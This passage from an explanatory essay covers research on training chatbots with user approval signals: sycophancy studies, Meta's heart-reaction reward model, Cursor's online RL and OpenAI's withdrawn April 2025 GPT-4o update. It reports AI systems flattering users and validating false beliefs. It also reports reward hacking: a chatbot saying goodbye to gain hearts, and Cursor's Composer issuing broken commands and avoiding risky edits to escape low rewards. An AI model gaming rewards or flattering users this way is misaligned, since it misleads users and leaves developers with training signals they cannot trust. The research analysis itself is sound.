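Besides the week of ordinary Claude.ai conversations described earlier, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They drew about 43,000 from each month except the last, for which they had partial data. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

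The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, were looking for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, of which they distinguish three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential*: the chatbot confirms doubtful or false beliefs, for instance that the tenant's landlord has bugged the flat.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, which might declare the landlord a bad person.
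- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or personal messages, as when the tenant sends an angry letter exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

A language model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind. In a comparison, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grades. A high grade means that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions, not that it did.

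Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, for all three kinds. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it can't be fully explained by users giving more generous ratings when they discuss relationships than when they debug code. The baseline was about 80%, so the advantage was at most about 20 percentage points.

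The researchers' study of ordinary conversations suggests what these users were approving of. In cases of reality distortion potential, the chatbot most often validated something the user already believed, and it rarely invented false information. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. This agreement may have strengthened their beliefs, but it differs from an experiment in which a chatbot argues people out of their opinions. Anthropic also stresses in its own summary of the research that users are not passive victims of manipulation, because they ask for these answers and usually accept them with little resistance.

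Action distortion potential is harder to distinguish from help. Its most common form was a complete script for a personal or professional matter, and a thumbs-up may mean only that the user got the message they asked for. In one test case the researchers invented, a tired, hungry user with a report due asks the chatbot to decide what they should do next. One answer orders them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers classify the direct order as supporting disempowerment, though many people would consider it good service.

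#### When there are signs of harm

In a small number of conversations, the user's own words suggested that the potential disempowerment had become real, which the researchers call *actualized* disempowerment. In ordinary Claude.ai use, they found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualized action distortion in 0.018%. Among the rated conversations, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, but the rate was substantially below the baseline where value judgements or actions seemed to have been distorted.

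The way the researchers identified harm partly explains why users seem to give a chatbot lower ratings once it has harmed them, except when the harm is a false belief. A conversation counted as actualized action distortion only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the chatbot's influence, for example by complaining that a message they had sent "wasn't me". Someone who has just written this is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of an adopted belief, by contrast, included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and in some cases the user thanked Claude. People who write such things would probably rate the conversation well.

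The contrast still fits the earlier point that users rate answers before they see the consequences. A person who has come to believe something false doesn't realize it is false. Regret over a message shows up in a conversation only if the user sends the message, sees the consequences and then returns to that conversation. Most users who regret what they sent may never return.

#### What the ratings can't settle

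Sharma, McCain and colleagues list several limits. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user who spent an hour on a family quarrel and also got a good recipe could have been rating either. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, as on other chatbots. Finally, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical reply, which they might have liked just as much.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs-up averaged about 78% from October 2024 to May 2025 and about 83% from June onwards. Disempowerment potential also became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. A type of conversation that occurred only in the later months would therefore score about 3 points above the overall baseline even if users liked it no better than other conversations at the time. The researchers compared flagged conversations with the baseline for all interactions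 and did not describe adjusting for month.

Time trends also weaken another piece of their evidence. Subject areas where disempowerment potential was common tended to make up a larger share of rated conversations in months with more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and 0.83 for personal relationships, but −0.92 for software development. But two quantities that both rise for 14 months will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern could arise even if users disliked disempowering answers in every area, provided they disliked them less in some areas than in others.

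They also checked whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness favoured the same kinds of answers as users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model's scores to select among them. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. For the tired user with the report, the reward model scored the direct order 0.838 and the more deferential answer −0.139, but it showed no strong preference of this kind across the whole set. The grading was noisy, which could hide a modest effect. Even so, users' approval of such conversations does not automatically carry over into a reward model trained on other judgements.

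### Experiments that measure both ratings and effects

Random assignment provides the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people seeking advice about a conflict with someone else. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Answers from 11 language models cleared the writer of blame in 51% of these cases on average. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked about hanging their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

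In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a conflict and an answer that either supported the person asking or followed the human verdict, then responded as if they were that person. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7.

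| Participant's response | Written conflict | Own conflict, discussed live |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of answer quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These results held when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues conclude that even a single interaction can have these effects.

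These experiments come close to showing that approval and influence go together, but they don't show that people approve of being influenced. The chatbot's agreement could separately raise the rating and strengthen the belief. The researchers also compared one kind of chatbot with another, so the less agreeable chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which is a possible mechanism similar to the selective evidence in the number example.

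Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions instead. They ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political topics and four language models. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. One-sided facts seemed to account for the change in attitudes, while validation seemed to account for people's enjoyment, as PsyPost also reports. If this is right, a chatbot could be warm towards the tenant while presenting evidence on both sides, and keep much of its appeal without hardening the tenant's view. The paper was still a preprint that had not passed peer review when PsyPost covered it.

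In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to sympathise first and disagree gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The baseline version, an ordinary chatbot, had none of these instructions.

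Two hundred people each used one of these versions to discuss three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective version lower than all the others on satisfaction and respect, and lower than the baseline on trust. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. The table shows what happened to participants' opinions, along with each version's accuracy in a separate automated test in which a simulated user kept challenging its answers.

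| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Opinions changed about equally often with every version, so how often the objective chatbot changed people's minds probably doesn't explain why they thought less of it. But each version had only about 150 discussions, too few to rule out modest differences. The kind of change may have differed, since fewer discussions with the objective version ended with a stronger opinion, and the odds of losing confidence were about five times those for the baseline. The evidence on confidence is tentative, because the overall difference between versions just missed significance after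 the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

Naveed and Fain also tested practical help by having 198 other people draft two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the versions. The emails improved by similar amounts whichever version people used. The objective version prompted people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but this made no detectable difference to the final quality. The tasks were fairly easy, so better feedback may have had little room to make a difference.

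The two studies suggest that more flattery doesn't always bring more approval. On one benchmark with two possible answers, the baseline agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for a neutral chatbot. Once a chatbot is that agreeable, further agreement may add little approval. A developer who relied on these satisfaction ratings would have a reason to avoid the objective version but no clear reason to replace the baseline with the hard-sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain note that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so participants may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

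### Users who want to be corrected

Many people say they want something other than agreement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect of AI. Such answers may describe an ideal that people don't apply during a conversation. But Biswas and Lin found that replies asking chatbots for evidence or disputing their claims were fairly common, which suggests that people sometimes act on that ideal.

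Some users also object to flattery when they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.46% of the online discussions it examined. These users worried that ChatGPT validated harmful ideas and failed to push back, and some thought constant validation could lead people to cut themselves off from friends who disagreed with them. Others reported benefits, including one who credited the chatbot's validation with improving a woman's mental health. The percentage is a share of discussions, so it doesn't show how many users dislike flattery. The posts also don't show how their writers use the thumbs buttons, and someone who objects to sycophancy in general could still approve of an answer that takes their side.

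The experiments provide some of the best evidence that people tolerate disagreement. The objective version's satisfaction score of 3.76 is well above the middle of a five-point scale. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.46 points higher, or about 9%, which implies that the less agreeable one averaged around 5 out of 7. People liked a frank chatbot somewhat less than an agreeable one, but they didn't reject it. If they could only choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down, many might have given either chatbot a thumbs-up.

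### How far approval tracks influence

A thumbs-up is poor evidence that a chatbot has changed someone's mind. In the policy discussions, chatbot versions with different ratings changed opinions about equally often. But approval and persuasion both rose when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let their AI persuaders write at length, though participants may have been approving of how much they felt they had learned.

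Users' approval follows agreement more closely than influence, at least up to the level of agreement that ordinary chatbots already show. But agreement can also influence people by making them surer of what they already think, and in the experiments on personal conflicts it made them less willing to put things right. If training on user feedback rewards influence, current evidence suggests it probably does so by rewarding agreement. Persuasion experiments mostly measure other kinds of influence, so they are a poor guide to the size of this effect.

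None of these studies recorded a user's opinion before and after an everyday conversation along with the button they pressed.

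## How a button press becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the chatbot produces during training, but users mark answers only occasionally. The Meta researchers who trained a chatbot on heart reactions describe how they turned these occasional marks into scores for every answer. In the Meta AI chatbot, a user leaves a heart by pressing and holding a reply and then choosing the symbol.

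### Why Meta chose users, and why it chose hearts

Han and colleagues argue that a developer's real aim is to give chatbot users "utility, delight, and trust", and that satisfying an annotator is at best a stand-in for this. They admit that a heart reaction is a stand-in too. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to collect in bulk, easy to read as positive or negative, and connected with long-term satisfaction.

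To check the last of these, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether the same users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for differences such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 40% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%.

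This is reasonable evidence that hearts aren't random noise. It is much weaker evidence that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users, because people who already like a product are more likely both to react warmly and to come back. Assuming the ratio counts hearts per message, an increase of 10 percentage points is also about 100 times the usual rate, since only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Meta's most heavily trained version later raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the whole association were causal, that would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

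Retention also doesn't show that the chatbot helped the user. In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that made them less conciliatory. Users who return daily for reassurance count as retained, just like those who return daily for working code.

### Training a model to predict hearts

The Meta team built a dataset of a million examples from live conversations. Each example contained up to 10 turns of conversation history, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the user had given the reply a heart or 0 if not. About 100,000 examples were labeled 1. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many hearts takes roughly 100 million messages.

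Most 0 labels mean only that the user didn't react, so a reply the user found good enough gets the same label as one the user disliked. The label therefore shows whether someone pressed the heart, which is a narrower measure than whether the reply was good or bad.

The team then took a small language model with 8 billion parameters, replaced the part that outputs text with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to estimate the probability of a heart. They call the result P[Love]. The training minimised a quantity called binary cross-entropy. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's role-playing chatbots, write out the formula for predictors of this kind. With *s* for the label and *p* for the predicted probability, it is

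loss = −[*s* × log *p* + (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*)]

Only one half of the formula applies to any one example. Suppose the model gives a reply a 2% chance of a heart. If the user gave none, the loss is −log(0.98), or about 0.02. If the user did give one, the loss is −log(0.02), or about 3.9, and training makes a large correction so that similar replies score higher in future. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

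The team tested the finished model on 5,000 later conversations. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it would score the first higher about 85% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 72% reported earlier for a reward model trained on annotators' choices, because annotators compare two answers to the same question, while the two replies here come from different conversations. A model can therefore do well by detecting affectionate chats, where people give hearts more often than they do when asking for unit conversions. Nie and colleagues found that their own predictors could also score well by detecting the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

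Han and colleagues studied part of this problem in a smaller experiment. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these separate labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs, so separate labels can evidently teach a model to compare answers. However, the labels came from paid judges who had compared both answers, and did not depend on a user's mood or on whether the user bothered to react.

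### What a predicted 50% means

If the training data had contained hearts at their natural rate of 0.1%, a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore raised the share of hearts in the dataset to 10%. This gives the model more hearts to learn from, but it also inflates every probability it predicts.

If 1,000 out of a million live messages have hearts, a dataset that is 10% hearts can include all 1,000 of them but only 9,000 of the 999,000 without hearts. Each message without a heart in the dataset then represents 111 live ones.

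Now take all the replies in the dataset that the model scores at 50%. If its estimates are accurate for the dataset, 100 replies with hearts will come with 100 without. In live use those second 100 stand for 11,100, so the true rate is

100 / (100 + 11,100) = 0.9%

By the same arithmetic, a score of 90% corresponds to about 7.5%, and a score of 10%, the average in the dataset, corresponds to the ordinary rate of 0.1%. The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a developer who only wants to rank replies can ignore it. But it shrinks the gap between 50% and 90% from 40 points to less than 7, which matters if the developer adds the score to other scores.

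Before any training took place, Han and colleagues tested the predictions on 10 earlier versions of the chatbot. They ran each version on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged its predicted scores, and compared the averages with changes in the rate of heart reactions when real users had tried those versions. The correlation was 0.95. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone would mostly favour a positive tone.

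None of those 10 versions had been trained to raise the score. A predictor that is accurate for ordinary chatbots can still be wrong about one trained to raise the score, because that training rewards replies the predictor overrates.

### Weighing hearts against other rewards

The team did not train on hearts alone because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when refusing is right. As a result, P[Love] gave some proper refusals low scores. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only marginally, so the team kept them and also relied on two reward models trained on annotators' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The method was intended to reduce dependence on annotators, but they still had a large part in it.

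The team compared three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

An example with invented scores shows how such weights can matter when a developer adds the rewards together. The tenant from earlier says that only a legal cap will stop greedy landlords, and the chatbot drafts two replies. The balanced reply explains the drawbacks of caps and scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for hearts. The warm reply praises the tenant's sense of justice, skips the drawbacks, and scores 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for hearts.

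| Weight on hearts | Balanced reply | Warm reply | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 | Balanced |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.83 | Balanced |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Warm |

The order flips at a weight of 0.14, where the warm reply's advantage of 0.5 on hearts exactly offsets its disadvantage of 0.1 on helpfulness (0.14 × 0.5 = 0.7 × 0.1). The warm reply can therefore rank first without anyone deciding that warmth matters more than balance, because a modest weight is enough when drafts differ a lot in their heart scores and only a little in their helpfulness scores.

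Meta's arrangement was less direct because the team gave each reward its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] scored replies to prompts from live conversations. The weights set how much each of these tasks influenced the chatbot's training, and the rewards competed because all three tasks shared one set of parameters. Because the prompts were separate, the helpfulness model did not mark down a charming but useless reply to a live prompt during training.

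The team used a repeated form of best-of-N sampling. The chatbot wrote four drafts for each prompt, and the team trained it towards the highest-scoring one. This ran for roughly 10,000 rounds of 128 examples each. A penalty limited how far the chatbot's behaviour could move from the original version's.

### What happened with real users

Meta then ran an A/B test, a trial that assigns users at random to different versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

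| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version clearly produced a gain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval is from under 1% to about 19%, so its true gain may be slight. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts and leave several hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

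The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report a drop of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but a percentage of this score has no fixed meaning. The helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change those differences, but it would turn the 16% drop into a 2% drop. If the published figures are the model's raw scores, the training formula can convert the differences into how often annotators would choose one answer over another. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below, which implies about 52%.

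This loss may reflect more than a disagreement between users and annotators, even if one accepts Meta's case against annotators. When the team sorted the test by type of use, the heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A rise there is little evidence of whether the chatbot became better or worse at explaining a tenancy agreement, for which the helpfulness score, whatever its faults, is more relevant.

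The team also read the replies. The most visible change was a brighter, bubblier tone with more exclamation marks, which an automatic sentiment classifier confirmed. Length hardly changed. In one example, where a user has thanked the chatbot, the ordinary reply wishes them a wonderful rest of the day, and the reply with the higher heart score wishes them a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". The test shows that training on hearts changed the chatbot's manner. It doesn't show whether the training also made the chatbot more sycophantic, in the sense of endorsing what users believed, because the measures that Han and colleagues published don't include how often each version took the user's side.

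### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Users often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. P[Love] could not distinguish goodbyes that ended pleasant chats from other goodbyes, so saying goodbye raised the score whether or not the chat had been pleasant.

The aggressive version used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, about four times the baseline rate. Goodbyes were most common when a prompt was unclear or contained no real request. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times in a row, and the chatbot answered each message with a goodbye and good wishes. Both versions trained on hearts were also about half as likely as the baseline to end a reply with a question, such as an offer of further help.

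This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. But it accounts for little of the measured gain. If a "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart in live use, the extra goodbyes from the aggressive version would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%, compared with the measured gain of 28%. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, presumably the change in tone. The goodbyes are easy to notice because they are absurd, but a developer who searched only for absurd replies would miss the shift towards warmth, which brought in far more hearts and which nobody would report as a fault.

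Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight on the heart score, and they saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate version. They suggest it would be better to count the heart score only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. That should allow a farewell when a user is leaving but not when a user has just asked something.

P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. People evidently do reward information, since the team found that some of the messages users rewarded with hearts were factual answers they took to be correct. But users often can't check an answer before they rate it, so this weakness is probably to be expected. If the tenant sends a heart for a clear but wrong answer about notice periods, the dataset records a false statement as a success. A reward model would need its own knowledge of tenancy law to discount that heart,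 and the labels wouldn't reward it for using that knowledge. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

### Learning from good and bad labels directly

A developer can also train a chatbot without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to do this, still needs two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better, but someone who presses thumbs-up has normally seen only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method for this kind of data. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only replies labelled good or bad, which can all come from different conversations. The researchers expected such labels to be weaker evidence than comparisons, but so much cheaper and more plentiful that quantity would compensate.

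The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and that each further gain matters less to them than the last. KTO applies this to how much more likely a reply has become during training:

*r* = log(probability of the reply now / probability of the reply before training)

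It then compares *r* with a reference point, *z*, which estimates how far the chatbot's replies in general have moved from where they started. The loss for each labelled reply is

good reply: λ<sub>good</sub> × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))]

bad reply: λ<sub>bad</sub> × [1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))]

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. β sets how quickly σ levels off, and the two λs set how much good and bad labels count. Training lowers the total loss, which it can do by making good replies more likely, and bad replies less likely, relative to the reference point.

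Suppose a user gave a thumbs-up to a reply for which *r* is now 5. The chatbot has become about 150 times as likely to write that exact text, but small changes in the probability of each word can produce this increase because they multiply over a long reply. With *z* at 1 and β at 0.1, the loss is 1 − σ(0.4), or 0.40. If further training raises *r* to 15 while *z* stays at 1, the loss falls to 0.20. If *z* also rises by 10, the loss stays at 0.40. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the chatbot to learn what in particular made a reply good.

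Because σ flattens out at both ends, replies with an extreme *r* have almost no further effect on training. This can protect the chatbot from mislabelled examples, such as an accidental thumbs-up on a reply that training has already made very unlikely. It can also keep the chatbot from learning from examples that are correct but difficult.

The two λs compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that good labels carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. The users who rated conversations with Claude gave about four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so each thumbs-down would need to count for about 2.7 to 4 times as much as a thumbs-up. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, adjusted the weights, and still got better results than DPO with the complete data.

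KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO correctly answered 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 40.0% for DPO. Another KTO model used only one reply per prompt in training, which cut the training data by 72%. An AI judge preferred its answers to a set of reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, but the margins of error overlap.

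These results show that single labels can carry nearly as much useful information as comparisons, but not that thumbs from a live product can, because Ethayarajh and colleagues got most of their labels by splitting up existing comparisons and marking the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. KTO also makes replies like the approved ones more likely regardless of why users approved, so it doesn't protect against users approving of the wrong thing. In later simulations, chatbots trained with KTO learned to manipulate their users.

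Meta's predictor counts an unrated reply as a failure, but KTO leaves it out of the training data. A chatbot trained with KTO therefore learns only from the small minority of users who press a button.

### Other products that train on reactions

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings to a 2025 update of GPT-4o (discussed in the next section). Nie and colleagues report a more cautious use of these ratings at Meta. Meta's chatbots play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict five reactions: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes.

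The predictors for thumbs-up and for carrying on agreed well with the team's main reward model, which they had trained on annotators' choices. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged all such predictors unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. The predictor therefore scores long answers above useful questions.
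- Thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which allows the shortcut described earlier.
- The predictor relies too much on signs that the user was already happy earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

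The first two problems match what Han and colleagues saw with hearts, where the trained chatbots asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. The two teams worked on different products at the same company, so their similar results suggest that these problems come from when people press the button and have little to do with its symbol.

The team became more cautious after the release of version 12 failed. Their reward model for live conversations scored its answers above version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons, which was unusually high. A second reward model, for conversations with Meta's own testers, did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, active users used the chatbot 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to give kinds of replies that the first reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat any figure above 65% as a warning.

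They kept the thumbs-up predictor in a smaller role. When they choose which of several drafts to use as training examples, they add its output to a score that comes mainly from annotators. The chatbot that kept saying goodbye had also learned from selected drafts, so selection alone isn't a safeguard. Including the annotators' score probably helps more. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so their score protects users better from needless goodbyes than from engaging replies that contain mistakes.

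The team also found that correcting the reward doesn't always prevent unwanted behavior. They removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations.

Outside general chat, some developers use a reaction as the reward with no predictor in between. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works in Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

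0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Users accept or reject every suggestion they see, so Cursor doesn't face the shortage of feedback that Meta had to correct for. The company releases a new version and collects users' reactions to it within two hours. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

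Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can use users' responses to produce a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

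Cursor's Composer also learned to hack its reward. The team had been discarding cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this when the share of replies containing edits fell sharply, and they changed the reward. Meta's chatbots, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training, and in Meta's data a question seldom earned a heart.

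## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and had to explain publicly how it used thumbs ratings. OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

### From release to withdrawal

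OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It had expected a fairly subtle change. By the weekend users were posting examples of excessive praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

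On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults, and every user had the older version by late Tuesday.

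The most detailed outside account is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Other users complained that the chatbot called them geniuses.

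OpenAI also listed more serious behaviour than those comic examples. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It might have praised the plan to stop paying rent that the tenant had in earlier sections, or agreed that the landlord deserved a furious letter. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened.

### User approval as a reward

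OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

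The company believes, however, that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a reward can weaken a signal even if nobody reduces that signal's weight, because every added reward competes with those already there, as the invented scores for a balanced and a warm reply illustrated. OpenAI did not disclose what its primary signal measures, how much weight the thumbs had, or how it converted them into scores. Outsiders therefore can't work out how strongly the new reward competed with the old one, although they partly can for Meta's hearts.

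It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings as a reward was. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it teaches models by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as though this were routine. Three days later it called the signal "additional". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the OpenAI post of the same name, Willison (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI had not used thumbs data this way before, which surprised him because the company had been collecting the data for a couple of years. OpenAI's two statements are compatible if it had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples, or if it already had one reward based on them and added another.

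### User approval as evidence for release

Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which OpenAI uses to compare thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

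Before a release, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with the model to judge its behaviour, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong. One member said it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI released HH anyway because the figures from users were favourable.

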